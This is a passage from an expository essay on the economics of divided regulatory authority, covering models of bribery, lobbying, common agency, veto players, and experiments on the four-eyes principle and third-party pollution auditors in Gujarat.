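Dividing regulators can also reduce open lobbying. Fiocco and Scarpa, in *The regulation of interdependent markets*, consider two monopolies whose products are substitutes, such as gas and electricity. Each firm can spend money to persuade a regulator to give the firm's profits more weight.

A single regulator looks at both markets together. If the gas company wins permission to sell more, extra electricity becomes less valuable to consumers, so the regulator reduces the electricity company's output. Each firm's lobbying therefore harms the other, and both lobby more than they would in isolation. With separate regulators, the electricity regulator ignores the gas market, so the gas company's success no longer harms the electricity company, and both spend less on lobbying.

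The drawback is that each regulator neglects the effect of its decisions on the other market. Fiocco and Scarpa find that separation is still worthwhile when the products are close enough substitutes, because firms would then compete most intensely to influence a single regulator. If regulators knew the firms' costs, the firms would have no rents to lobby for, and one regulator would be better. A single agency could get the same benefit by setting up two divisions that don't cooperate, since the benefit comes from what each official is told to care about.

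### Presidents who are cheap to bribe

In these models of regulation, the government can pay its overseers to be honest. Acemoglu and colleagues consider countries with weaker institutions, where politicians get their money from rents or bribes. They argue that checks that remove a president's rents can make him easier for a rich elite to buy.

A majority of the people in their model are poor, and they elect a president from their own group. His utility is

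*V* = α*v*(*R* + *b*) + (1 − α)*U*

Here *R* is his rents, *b* is any bribe he accepts, and *U* is the income of a typical poor person. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about his own money relative to the income of the poor. The function *v* rises with his money, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The elite organizes itself and offers bribes with probability *q*.

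Without checks, the president decides everything. With checks, he sets taxes and transfers but the legislator can reallocate the rents, so he leaves none, as in Forteza and Pereyra's two-move version of the argument for checks. Two propositions describe what happens next:

- *Without checks*, the president taxes at the maximum rate, keeps an amount *R*\* and gives the rest to the poor. The elite pays no bribe, even if it is organized.
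- *With checks*, nobody takes rents, and the poor receive all the revenue if the elite is not organized. If it is organized, it bribes the president, and the poor lose some or all of their transfers.

For example, suppose *v*(*R*) = 2√*R* and α = 1/3. A fifth of the population is rich (δ = 0.2), average income is 1, and the highest possible tax rate is 0.5, so the government can raise at most 0.5. One unit shared among the poor, who are 80% of the population, raises each poor person's income by 1/0.8 = 1.25. The president values that at 2/3 × 1.25, or about 0.83. An extra unit for himself is worth (1/3)/√*R*, which equals 0.83 when *R* is 0.16. Without checks, he therefore keeps 0.16 and gives the poor the remaining 0.34.

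With checks, the politician has no rents, so he values the first part of any bribe highly. The elite could take 0.10 from the poor by paying him only about 0.016. Without checks, he already has 0.16 in rents, and the same favor would cost the elite about 0.116, which is more than it would gain. The elite's best offer under checks is a bribe of 0.16 in return for policies that take 0.32 from the poor. The bribe adds 1/3 × 0.8, or about 0.27, to his utility, and the harm to the poor reduces it by the same amount.

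The poor as a group lose 0.16 for certain without checks. With checks they lose 0.32 with probability *q*, or 0.32*q* on average. They prefer checks only if *q* is below 1/2. In general, when the president cares enough about the poor to leave them some transfers, they prefer to have no checks if

*q* > *v*′(*R*\*)*R*\* / *v*(*R*\*)

where *v*′(*R*\*) is the value to him of a little more money when he already has *R*\*. If he cares more about money (α above about 0.38 in this example), an organized elite takes the whole transfer, and the threshold becomes *R*\* divided by total revenue.

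An elite can lose by becoming too well organized. In the example, its average gain from bribery is 0.16*q*, which approaches 0.08 as *q* approaches 1/2. When *q* exceeds 1/2, voters remove the checks and the gain falls to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why voters in several Latin American referendums gave up checks on their presidents.

The argument holds only if the president cares about the people who elected him. If he cared only about money (α = 1), he would take the entire budget once the checks were gone, so the poor would always want to keep the checks. Voters also have to judge how likely bribery is, and they may get this wrong, particularly if the warnings come from a president who wants more power.

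Acemoglu and colleagues report that their main result survives when the legislature can veto every part of the policy, and when one body sets taxes and another spends the revenue. But adding a judge can change the numbers considerably. An incorruptible court that blocks bribery with probability *s* reduces the chance of a successful bribe from *q* to (1 − *s*)*q*. A corruptible judge may also help if he comes from the poor and the elite has to bribe him too. In the worked example, the elite would then pay the president and the judge 0.04 each, and take 0.16 from the poor instead of 0.32. The poor would then prefer checks unless bribery were certain.

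The poor are protected because the elite must compensate two people for the same harm. A judge from the rich group would need no bribe, since he would gain from the policy anyway, and the poor would again lose 0.32. The second judge also no longer protects them if politicians and judges are greedy enough (α above about 0.47), because the elite then gains by bribing both and taking the whole transfer.

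### Buying a change and buying a veto

Because any one veto player can block a change to existing policy, a veto is cheaper to buy than a change. Suppose three bodies must all consent to any change, and winning them over would cost a firm 3 million, 5 million and 8 million. The firm would have to pay all three, 16 million in total, to get a new subsidy, but could stop a new tax by paying only the cheapest 3 million. If any two of the three could decide, either outcome would cost 8 million.

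Dividing authority can change these prices. A single office with all the power and all the rents might have cost 20 million to buy, in which case division has made both the subsidy and the veto cheaper. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this danger. A firm may also face higher prices than it expected, because the last body to agree can hold out for more once the firm has paid the others.

Honest mistakes follow a similar pattern. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2013) draws on work by Sah and Stiglitz to distinguish between taking a bad decision and rejecting a good one. Suppose two regulators make mistakes independently, and each approves 20% of bad proposals and rejects 10% of good ones. If both must approve, only 4% of bad proposals pass, but 19% of good ones fail. If either can approve alone, 36% of bad proposals pass and only 1% of good ones fail.

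Laffont suggests American merger control as a possible example of using several regulators to guard against mistakes. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can all contest a merger, so a harmful merger must get past all of them. A harmless merger is also more likely to be challenged. The 4% figure assumes that the regulators' mistakes are independent. If their mistakes are correlated, it could be as high as 20%.

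### Legislators who buy each other's votes

The person offering the bribe may be another politician. Nakaguma (2020), in *Checks and Balances and Vote Buying in Legislatures*, models two groups of voters, each with one legislator. In each period, one legislator, chosen at random, proposes how to divide a budget of 1 among spending on each group and rents. Under checks and balances, the existing policy continues unless the other legislator approves the proposal. Each group then decides whether to re-elect its legislator.

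To win approval, the proposer can compromise by spending enough on the other group that its voters want their legislator to agree. Or he can give that group nothing and pay its legislator to betray it. A legislator who does this loses his seat, so his price is the rents he would have received under the existing policy plus the value of re-election.

Suppose legislators value the next period at 0.8 as much as the present one, and each gets rents of 0.1 under the existing policy. Nakaguma's formulas then give these results:

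| Arrangement | Total rents | Left for voters |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Approval through compromise | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Approval through vote buying | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The same rule can therefore nearly halve rents or nearly double them. With vote buying, the opposing legislator takes 0.5 of the budget, the proposer takes 0.1, and the proposer's voters receive the remaining 0.4. Those voters may support the bribe if a compromise would have cost them more.

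Compromise is more likely when the two groups benefit from each other's spending, when the existing policy treats them roughly equally, and when legislators value staying in office. Vote buying is more likely in a polarized society, because each group gains little from money spent on the other. In a version of the model with many groups, requiring more votes lowers rents if proposers compromise but raises them if proposers buy votes, because they have more legislators to pay. Better courts and news media make compromise more likely by increasing the cost of a bribe.

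Nakaguma's main example is Brazil's *mensalão* ("big monthly payment") scandal of 2005. A party leader alleged that the treasurer of the governing Workers' Party was offering allied deputies about R$30,000 a month (then about $12,000). Investigators found that much of the money came from public companies, through fictitious contracts and overbilling. The scheme focused on leaders of flexible center parties, who together influenced about 175 deputies, more than a third of the total.

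President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva denied knowing about the scheme, and investigators never directly implicated him. His approval fell by 15 percentage points among voters with incomes above the minimum wage but by only 8 points among poorer voters. He won re-election in 2006 with 60.8% of the valid votes. This fits the idea that voters tolerate corruption when it comes with policies they like. But the economy was doing well and the government had expanded payments to poor families, so many people may have voted for Lula without approving of any bribe.

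### Capture when nobody pays a bribe

In Agrell and Gautier's model of soft capture, a regulator gives the government the firm's free but less accurate study instead of doing its own. Reimbursing the regulator for the cost of its own study doesn't prevent this, because the regulator could take the money and still use the firm's study. The government has to reward accuracy, which costs more than reimbursement.

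Suppose a regulator can either do a proper study, which costs it 3 and is right nine times in ten, or submit the firm's study, which is available at no cost and is right six times in ten. The government pays the regulator only when the report is correct. A reward of 10 makes the two choices equally attractive, because a proper study earns the regulator 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 on average and the firm's study earns 0.6 × 10 = 6. The government therefore pays an average of 9 for work that costs 3. If the firm also offers the regulator a bribe worth 0.6 on average for using its study, the reward must rise to 12.

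This can be too expensive. Agrell and Gautier find that a government may do better by accepting the firm's study and placing less trust in it, if the study is accurate enough. The government may also do better with no regulator. However, accepting the firm's study doesn't allow the government to cut the regulator's funding. The firm supplies information only because the regulator might otherwise collect something better, so the regulator still needs staff who could do the research, even if they never do it.

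Rewarding accuracy also requires that the truth come out later. In the model it does, because the government offers the firm a choice of contracts designed to reveal the firm's costs. A regulator who judges the risk of a rare accident might wait decades to learn whether the judgment was accurate.

Separation helped in Laffont and Martimort's model by making a secret deal less profitable for the regulator. Soft capture involves no deal, so the saving they found does not arise here. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. Two regulators could each hold a formal veto while the firm controlled what both knew. A second regulator with its own source of information might do better, but Agrell and Gautier don't model that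 case.

### When division raises the price of an official, and when it lowers it

Laffont and Martimort reach a different conclusion from Acemoglu and colleagues partly because they assume different reasons for an official to refuse a bribe. In Laffont and Martimort's model, the government rewards officials for refusing, and separation reduces the reward it needs to offer. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the president is expensive to bribe because of his own rents, and checks remove those rents without replacing them.

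The two models also differ in what the person making the offer knows. Only the company knew what the fuel regulator's silence was worth, so she had to ask for less. The elite knows exactly what the president would accept, so dividing the government doesn't make it harder to choose the right bribe. Separation is more likely to help when it keeps useful information from whoever sets the price, and when the regulators don't share that information with each other.

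It also matters whether both bodies control the decision the outsider wants to buy. In the basic model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the legislator can reallocate rents but does not control taxes and transfers, so the elite needs to bribe only the president. The judge from the poor group makes bribery less damaging because the elite has to pay him too for the same policy.

An official salary could bring the two results closer together. The basic model by Acemoglu and colleagues doesn't include one, but suppose that in the worked example the constitution keeps the checks and pays the president 0.04 from tax revenue. The elite's best bribe falls from 0.16 to 0.12, and the poor lose 0.16 to it instead of 0.32. When *q* is 1/2, the poor lose 0.04 to the salary and an average of 0.08 to bribery. Their total loss is 0.12, compared with an average of 0.16 under either constitution without the salary.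 Checks are therefore more likely to protect voters if the state can replace some of the president's lost rents with official pay.

Poor countries may find it hardest to separate regulatory powers. Laffont and Meleu's *Separation of Powers and Development* (2001) treats separation as a way to make regulation collusion-proof at lower cost. It finds that separation is more valuable in developing countries, but that the conditions that make it more valuable also make it more expensive to introduce.

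## Models of one agent under several principals: weaker incentives and deadlock

A public agency such as the FTC usually has to satisfy several principals, even when nobody is trying to bribe it. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) distinguishes two ways this can happen. Several principals may choose the same agent, as when manufacturers use one broker to sell their goods, and any of them could leave. Or the agent may already have the power to make a decision that everyone affected tries to influence, as when state and federal governments tax the same firm. Most public oversight fits the second case, as does an AI system that takes instructions from both its developer and its users.

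### When competing principals reach the best joint outcome

Competition between principals doesn't have to produce a bad decision. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, consider principals who know each other's preferences and can see what the agent decides. Each principal offers a payment for each decision the agent might take, and the agent takes the one that pays the most in total.

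Their example can be told as a land sale. A city is selling two plots and doesn't care who gets them. Developer A values the first plot at 6 million, the second at 5 million and the pair at 8 million. Developer B values them at 5, 6 and 7 million. The total value is highest, at 12 million, if the city sells the first plot to A and the second to B.

Suppose A offers 1 million for the first plot, nothing for the second and 3 million for both, while B offers 1, 2 and 3 million respectively. Each developer's offers differ by exactly as much as the plots differ in value to him, so A would gain 5 million whether he bought the first plot, the second or both. Bernheim and Whinston call such offers "truthful", and prove that when all principals make them, the agent takes the decision that is best for the group. Here the city sells the first plot to A and the second to B, and collects 3 million.

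Other offers can trap the developers in a worse result. If each offers 7 million for the pair and nothing for a single plot, A may end up with both, which are worth only 8 million to him. Neither developer can improve the result alone, because a reasonable offer for one plot is useless unless the other developer bids for the second. Bernheim and Whinston argue that the truthful offers are more stable, but the good result still depends on principals making serious offers for every alternative.

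The best result for the group may also be poor for some of its members or for people outside it. *Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, 1997) applies the theory to lobbies that compete for government payments. In the model, the lobbies avoid wasteful taxes and subsidies but bid against each other until the government has captured all the gain. If the two plots in the example were a public park, the people who walk there could also lose, because they would have made no offer.

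### Hidden effort

Principals often see an agent's results but not the work behind them. Bernheim and Whinston show in *Common Agency* that separate principals still pay as little as possible for whatever action the agent takes, since any one of them can cancel out the others' offers and substitute a cheaper scheme. But they generally get the wrong action, unless hidden effort would have done no harm to principals who cooperated, for example because the agent doesn't mind risk or already wants what the principals want.

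According to Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (2009), the economist Avinash Dixit used a model of this kind in 1996 to explain why public agencies rarely offer strong financial incentives. The university lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009) give a derivation, which is simplest with a single task.

The agent chooses an amount of effort *x*. The principals see a result equal to *x* plus luck, where luck averages zero and has variance σ². They pay a fixed amount plus a bonus *s* for each unit of the result. The agent's payoff is

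expected pay − ½*r*σ²*s*² − ½*kx*²

Here *r* measures how much the agent dislikes risk, and *k* measures how quickly the cost of extra effort rises. One more unit of effort earns the agent *s* and costs it *kx*, so the agent chooses *x* = *s*/*k*.

Start with one principal, who values each unit of the result at 1. It can adjust the fixed pay until the agent is just willing to take the job, so it chooses the bonus that makes their total gain as large as possible:

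*s*/*k* − ½*r*σ²*s*² − *s*²/(2*k*)

This is largest when *s* = 1/(1 + *rk*σ²). The bonus is below 1 because it exposes the agent to luck, and the principal has to compensate the agent for that risk.

Now let *n* principals share the agent. Principal *i* values each unit at *v*ᵢ, and these values add up to 1. Call the total bonus *S* and the part that the other principals pay *T*. Principal *i* takes *T* as given and maximizes its joint gain with the agent:

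(*v*ᵢ + *T*)*S*/*k* − ½*r*σ²*S*² − *S*²/(2*k*)

The best choice satisfies *v*ᵢ + *T* − *S* = *rk*σ²*S*. Since *S* − *T* is principal *i*'s own bonus *s*ᵢ, this gives

*s*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ − *rk*σ²*S*

Adding up over all *n* principals gives *S* = 1 − *n*·*rk*σ²*S*, and therefore

*S* = 1/(1 + *n*·*rk*σ²)

The table uses *rk*σ² = 0.5. The agent's effort is proportional to the total bonus, and the last column compares the joint gain with what the principals could achieve by cooperating.

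| Principals acting alone | Total bonus | Share of the best joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 44% |

Each principal offers a bonus smaller than the value it places on a good result because it is, in effect, selling the agent insurance against a bad one. The agent accepts lower fixed pay in return. An insured agent works less hard, but the other principals bear part of that loss, so each principal sells too much insurance. An agent who didn't mind risk (*r* = 0) wouldn't need insurance, and the total bonus would be 1 however many principals there were.

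With three principals, the agent puts in 40% less effort than with one, but the joint gain falls by only 16%, because the agent benefits from working less and bearing less risk. A few principals may therefore do little harm, though the loss grows as more join.

In the lecture notes, each principal cares about a different task and sets a negative bonus on the other's task. The full incentive returns if each principal's payments can depend only on its own task. According to the notes, this is hard to arrange in politics, where information is difficult to keep separate.

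### Principals who want opposite things

Suppose an energy ministry values each unit of dam-building at 1.5 and an environment ministry values it at −0.5. The values still add up to 1, so with *rk*σ² = 0.5 the total bonus is again 0.50. The energy ministry offers 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, and the environment ministry offers −0.5 − 0.25 = −0.75, a penalty for building that cancels most of the energy ministry's bonus.

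Two ministries that each valued dams at 0.5 would offer 0.25 each, and the total would also be 0.50. Disagreement makes the offers larger, but in this model the incentive is weaker because there are more principals.

The example also shows why conflicting principals might protect against capture. If the energy ministry had sole control of the builder, it would set a bonus of 1.00, well above the 0.67 that is best for the two ministries together. The joint gain would then be 75% of the maximum, compared with 94% when both ministries interfere. But if the values were 1.1 and −0.1, sole control would achieve 99%, and adding a second principal would reduce the joint gain. In this example, dividing control produces a larger joint gain than sole control once the values are further apart than 1.25 and −0.25.

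In *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem*, Carrasco (2010) reports that Costa and colleagues found a similar result when they extended Dixit's model in 2005. When principals are strongly biased toward particular activities, competition between them can offset the biases, and two principals may do better than one.

### Leaving the checking to someone else

Principals can lose control of an agent even when they want the same thing from it. In Gailmard's model, two legislative committees both want an agency to complete a project cheaply. The agency knows how much of the cost is unavoidable, and either committee can pay for an audit to find out. Both committees learn the result, so each would prefer to *free-ride* by letting the other pay.

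Suppose the truth is worth 6 million to each of two committees and an audit always finds it. If the audit costs 5 million, one committee will pay for it. If it costs 15 million, neither should. But if it costs 8 million, neither will pay, although the truth is worth 12 million to them together. Free-riding is therefore a problem only for audits of intermediate cost. A committee that expects good publicity from exposing waste may be willing to pay more, which can get some of these audits done.

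Better audits can leave the committees worse off. Suppose the truth is worth 10 million to each committee, an audit costs 2 million, and each audit independently has a 70% chance of finding the truth. A second audit raises the chance to 91%, which is worth 2.1 million to the committee that pays for it, so both committees audit. If each audit's chance of success improves to 75%, a second audit adds less than 19 percentage points, worth about 1.9 million, so only one committee audits. The chance of finding the truth falls from 91% to 75%, and the committees' joint gain, after paying for audits, falls from 14.2 million to 13 million.

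The committees also set incentives less well when they don't know the agency's true costs. Each asks for less effort than would be ideal to limit how much it overpays, and neither counts the loss this causes the other. An audit that reveals the true costs removes this problem, because two committees that know them can get the same effort from the agency as one committee could.

Gailmard assumes that information leaks completely between overseers. This is often realistic for committees that hold public hearings, but the argument that separate regulators are harder to bribe assumed the opposite, that each kept its discoveries to itself. Sharing information between overseers can therefore reduce one problem and worsen another.

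### How far regulators should coordinate

If separate action causes the trouble, the principals could try acting together. Bernheim and Whinston suggest a go-between who is indifferent to risk, whom the principals pay according to results and who alone pays the agent. This achieves what full cooperation would, but only if the principals cannot also deal with the agent directly.

Partial coordination is harder to judge. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) models a firm whose manager can work to cut costs or inflate them for private benefit, for instance by buying supplies at high prices from a company he owns. Two regulators can inspect the firm for this self-dealing and can also demand that it meet a cost target. Two inspectors are more likely than one to find evidence.

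If the regulators coordinate fully, they do better than a single regulator. If they don't, they inspect more but set easier cost targets, and the manager works less at cutting costs. This happens because each regulator, acting separately, overvalues a side benefit of inspection. A manager who expects an inspection has less to gain from self-dealing, so it costs less to persuade him to do useful work.

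The effect on self-dealing depends on what the regulators coordinate. In the main example, regulators who agree on inspections but set payments separately get more self-dealing than a single regulator would. If they also choose their inspections separately, they inspect so much that self-dealing falls below its level under a single regulator. A joint inspection program without joint incentives may therefore be worse than no coordination.

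This conflicts with Gailmard's prediction of too little checking and with a 2007 model by Khalil, Martimort and Parigi, in which principals who fail to coordinate monitor less. Caro Burnett and Carrasco attribute the difference from the 2007 model partly to their assumption that one regulator's inspections make the other's more useful, and partly to the cost targets. Whether separate overseers check too little or too much therefore depends in each case on whether their checks duplicate or support each other.

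### A government that cannot keep its promises

Weaker control can be an advantage if the principal is likely to misuse strong control. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, offers this as a reason why governments have several regulators. Two regulators produce a less efficient result than one in the short run, and leave the firm with less profit from its private information. But they make it harder to renegotiate the firm's contract, and this can be worth more than the lost efficiency.

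For example, a government might order 100 units from a firm that admits to low costs but only 60 from one that claims high costs, to discourage low-cost firms from lying. Once a firm has claimed high costs and the government believes it, both would gain by raising the order to 100. A low-cost firm that expects this will lie. The threat to order only 60 works better if the government can't easily go back on it, and a second regulator can make that harder because it must also agree to any new deal.

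Carrasco finds another benefit of having several regulators when a firm must invest before they set their terms. A single regulator would take back much of what the firm gained by lowering its costs, so the firm invests too little. If two regulators each control one project, they compete for the firm's effort and leave it more of the gain, so it invests more and both projects cost less.

This is the opposite of Dixit's result. In Carrasco's model, each regulator pays only according to the cost of its own project, so neither can insure the firm against a bad outcome on the other's project. Principals who share one agent are therefore less likely to weaken its incentives if each rewards something different.

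### Policies that nobody can change

So far the principals have acted through payments and penalties. If they also need each other's consent to change the rules, disagreement can leave them unable to act. George Tsebelis developed the general theory in *Veto Players* (2002), and Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller had already studied the American case in *The Core of the Constitution* (1987). Both works represent policies as points in a space, which in the simplest version is a line.

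Suppose the line measures how strict a country's pollution rules are, from 0 to 10. The House of Representatives wants a strictness of 3, the Senate 5 and the president 8. Each prefers the option closest to its own position, and all three must agree to any new law.

If the existing policy is 4, nobody can change it. The House would reject anything stricter, and the other two would reject anything laxer. Nobody can change any other policy from 3 to 8 either, and this range is called the *core*. Policies outside the core can change. For example, all three would accept a move from 1 to 4.

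The width of the core depends on the most extreme veto players. Adding a fourth veto player at 6 would make no difference, because the House and the president already block everything it would block. Adding one at 9 instead would widen the core to the range from 3 to 9. The number of bodies that must consent is therefore a poor guide to how hard a policy is to change.

An agency can move policy within the core without being overruled. Suppose the law sets a strictness of 4, but the agency that enforces it prefers 7. If the agency enforces the rules at 7, the House and Senate would both like to return to 4, but the president prefers 7 and blocks the change. An agency that wanted 10 could go as far as 8 before it risked being overruled. If the Senate were the only principal, it could set the strictness to 5, its preferred level, in every case.

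Veto players protect a decision from anyone who controls only one of them, and that includes a decision a captured agency has already made. A polluter that controls only the House can't get the law relaxed from 4 to 3, because the Senate and president would refuse. But if it captures the agency instead, the agency can enforce the rules at 3, and the House will block any correction without being paid to.

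The example makes agencies look freer than they are. Each chamber has many members, Congress can override a president's veto, and principals can use budgets, hearings and dismissals without passing a new law. Hammond and Miller also thought the stability that deadlock brings was an advantage of the American system, because under simple majority rule over several issues, a majority may be able to replace any policy.

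### Voters who remove a check to get a reform

Voters can end a deadlock by taking away someone's veto. Suppose policy is stuck at 4 and a typical voter wants 7. If voters let the president decide alone, policy moves to 8, which is 1 unit from what the voter wants instead of 3. The voter gains as long as this 2-unit improvement outweighs her loss from the extra rents the president takes.

In Forteza and Pereyra's model, voters must make this choice without knowing whether the country needs the reform, so their decision depends heavily on whether they believe the president.

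Let δ measure how much the president favors reform for its own sake, where zero means he shares the voters' preferences. If the rents are worth 0.4 to him, his gain from obtaining special powers and carrying out the reform is 2δ + 1.4 when the country needs the reform and 2δ − 0.6 when it doesn't. He therefore calls for reform only when it is needed if δ is between −0.7 and 0.3, and calls for it regardless if δ is above 0.3.

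Voters who are only 60% sure that the country needs the reform may therefore give the powers to the moderate president but not to the enthusiast. Forteza and Pereyra compare this to Richard Nixon, an anti-communist, opening relations with China.

Larger rents make presidents less believable. If the rents were worth 1 to the president instead of 0.4, any president with δ above zero would call for reform whether or not the country needed it. When a reform is already popular, even a president who slightly prefers the existing policy may promise the reform to get the powers.

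Forteza and Pereyra think their explanation covers cases that the bribery model of Acemoglu and colleagues does not. The bribery model fits left-wing presidents such as Rafael Correa in Ecuador and Evo Morales in Bolivia, whose new constitutions won 64% and 61% of the vote in 2008 and 2009. But Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Carlos Menem in Argentina were also popular when they weakened checks in the 1990s, and their programs included market reforms that the rich wanted, such as privatization. The rich had little reason to bribe them to stop these reforms, so fear of such bribes can't easily explain why voters supported them.

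Deadlock is a plausible explanation for those cases, but the model assumes it by giving the legislature a fixed preference for the existing policy. Forteza and Pereyra acknowledge that the same party often controlled both branches in Latin America, which would make deadlock less likely. They also count the harm from rents over a single period. A constitutional change can outlast the president who asked for it, so voters who weigh the benefits of reform against only that president's rents may give up checks they would be better off keeping.

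## Controlled experiments with people: joint approval, lobbying and auditors' pay

Models of divided authority depend on how officials and lobbies behave, especially on whether two officials who are supposed to check each other will cooperate instead. Experiments can test this because the researcher decides who must approve a decision, who may pay for it and who appoints the checker.

### Two officials and one bribe

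Many organizations try to prevent corruption with the *four-eyes principle*, which requires at least two people to approve a decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 people at the University of Munich, who earned about €14 each on average. The instructions never mentioned bribery, but the payoffs imitated it. Each of ten rounds went as follows:

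1. A briber has 60 cents and can send any part of it to an official. The experimenter triples whatever he sends, because money is worth more to a poorly paid official than to a rich client.
2. The official either keeps the tripled sum or rejects it. If she rejects it, she keeps a third and the public gets the rest.
3. An official who kept the money can do the briber a favor, which costs her 20 cents, earns him 80 cents and costs the public €1.20. If she does nothing, the public loses only 20 cents.

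In some sessions "the public" was other participants, and in others it was a donation to Doctors without Borders.

An official who cared only about money would do nothing in return for a bribe in the last round. A briber who expected this would send nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Bribery in the game therefore depends on trust, as it does in reality, where a briber can't sue an official who takes the money and does nothing for it.

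Some bribers faced one official and others faced two who decided together. If the two disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that didn't bring agreement, the honest choice applied, so either official could veto the favor. If a single official would do the favor for a given bribe a quarter of the time, two who decided independently would both agree about 6% of the time.

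In fact, pairs did more favors than single officials. The last column of the table divides the average bribe by the success rate.

| Arrangement | Average bribe | Attempts that won a favor | Bribes paid per favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official, one briber | 16 cents | 25% | 64 cents |
| Two officials deciding separately, two bribers | 16 cents | 25% | 63 cents |
| Two officials deciding jointly, each paid the full bribe | 18 cents | 47% | 38 cents |
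| Two officials deciding jointly, splitting each bribe | 21 cents | 42% | 49 cents |

The last arrangement is closest to a real four-eyes rule, because the briber's money has to cover more than one official. Joint consent made the officials easier to bribe. Bribers sent more money, but they succeeded so much more often that each favor cost them less.

Profit explains part of this. Pairs who split the bribe did slightly fewer favors than pairs who each received it in full, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Pairs also responded more to the size of the bribe than single officials did. In Schikora's statistical model, single officials granted a favor 15% of the time for a bribe of 10 cents and 72% of the time for 50 cents. For pairs splitting the money, the figures were 7% and 90%. Refusing small bribes and rewarding large ones teaches a briber to pay more, and Schikora argues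 that two people are better than one at finding this strategy.

Officials also persuaded each other to do the favor. When a pair disagreed at first, they ended up doing it 73% of the time if each got the full bribe and 53% of the time if they split the bribe, although the reluctant official could have refused. In 56% of the 132 statements in their messages, officials argued for a strategy that would bring in more money. They mentioned the harm to others in only 12%. These messages come from pairs who had already disagreed twice, so other pairs may have reasoned differently.

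It is less clear that the conversation itself mattered, since officials had seen each other's choices before they could write to each other. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) compared pairs of officials who could communicate with pairs who could not, and found no significant difference. This was a student's seminar paper, and its experiment was small enough that it could easily have missed a real effect.

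Shared guilt is another possible explanation, because people who do harm together may each feel less responsible for it. Schikora did not measure guilt, but he suggests that acting in pairs did not lessen it. Many bribers sent 50 cents to pairs of officials who split the money, although 25 cents would have left bribers and officials with equal earnings. He interprets the extra as compensation for the guilt of both officials, since each was fully responsible for the harm. But the bribers may simply have been trying to make up for the split.

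The four-eyes principle seems to work differently on the briber's side. Requiring two people to agree on a bribe made no difference in a one-off laboratory game but reduced bribes in a repeated one. Repeated dealings therefore don't always help corrupt partners. A company that requires two signatures on payments may also get a better result than a ministry that requires two signatures on permits.

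The two officials in Schikora's experiment both gained from the same bribe, so their interests didn't conflict, and they stayed paired for all ten rounds. The experiment therefore tests what happens when an organization adds a second official with the same temptations as the first, which is probably common in practice. It doesn't test the argument of Persson and colleagues, who claimed that joint consent protects voters when the two bodies want different things.

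The officials also had nobody to report each other to. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) describes a bribery game that adds a separate monitor. The monitor must pay to report an attempted bribe, and a report has only a 50% chance of leading to a fine. This models whistleblowing more realistically, and a monitor who receives no share of the bribe has less reason to stay silent than a colleague who does.

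### Lobbies that bid for one policy

Bernheim and Whinston predicted that several lobbies competing for one agent could reach the best joint outcome, as long as each made a serious offer for every alternative. In *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, Kirchsteiger and Prat (1999) doubted that people would do this. They proposed a simpler "natural" equilibrium, in which each lobby offers money for at most one alternative. In Bernheim and Whinston's land sale, for example, the developers might each bid only for the pair of plots, and they would then miss the more valuable split.

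Kirchsteiger and Prat ran an experiment in which the two theories predicted different choices by the agent. The agent chose the "natural" alternative in 65% of the matches and the one that Bernheim and Whinston's theory predicts in less than 5%. In the rest, at least 30% of the total, the agent chose something that neither theory predicted. The published version, *Inefficient equilibria in lobbying* (2001), also gives the 65% and 5% figures.

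This weakens the hope that competition between principals will produce a good compromise on its own. A compromise is often nobody's favorite, so it may attract no offers. However, the result comes from one game, designed to separate the two theories. Professional lobbyists have more time than the participants to work out their offers, and can ask each other what they would accept.

A lobby may also have to win over two politicians who are competing with each other. *Tacit Lobbying Agreements* (2010) describes an experiment in which one lobbyist could give money to two election candidates in the hope of lower taxes. If only one candidate adopted the lobbyist's policy, he risked losing votes to the other, so the lobbyist needed both to adopt it. She never succeeded when the three met only once, but some groups that met repeatedly settled on much less redistribution without any open agreement.

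The candidates' interests conflicted with each other, unlike those of Schikora's officials, and in a single meeting this conflict was enough to protect voters. Over repeated meetings, each candidate could learn that the other would go along with the lobbyist, and the protection became less reliable.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor: Gujarat

Laboratory games involve small sums and invented harms. The best field evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors of real industrial plants. Who chooses and pays the auditors also matters for AI companies.

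Since 1996, the state's High Court has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. Under the rules, the regulator can strike off an auditor who files false reports, and an audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

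But the plants hired and paid the auditors themselves, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. A plant didn't need to pay a separate bribe, because it could offer the auditor next year's contract. Plants under this system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

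The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years, in 2009 and 2010, and had four parts:

- *Assignment:* the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
- *Central payment:* auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central fund, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
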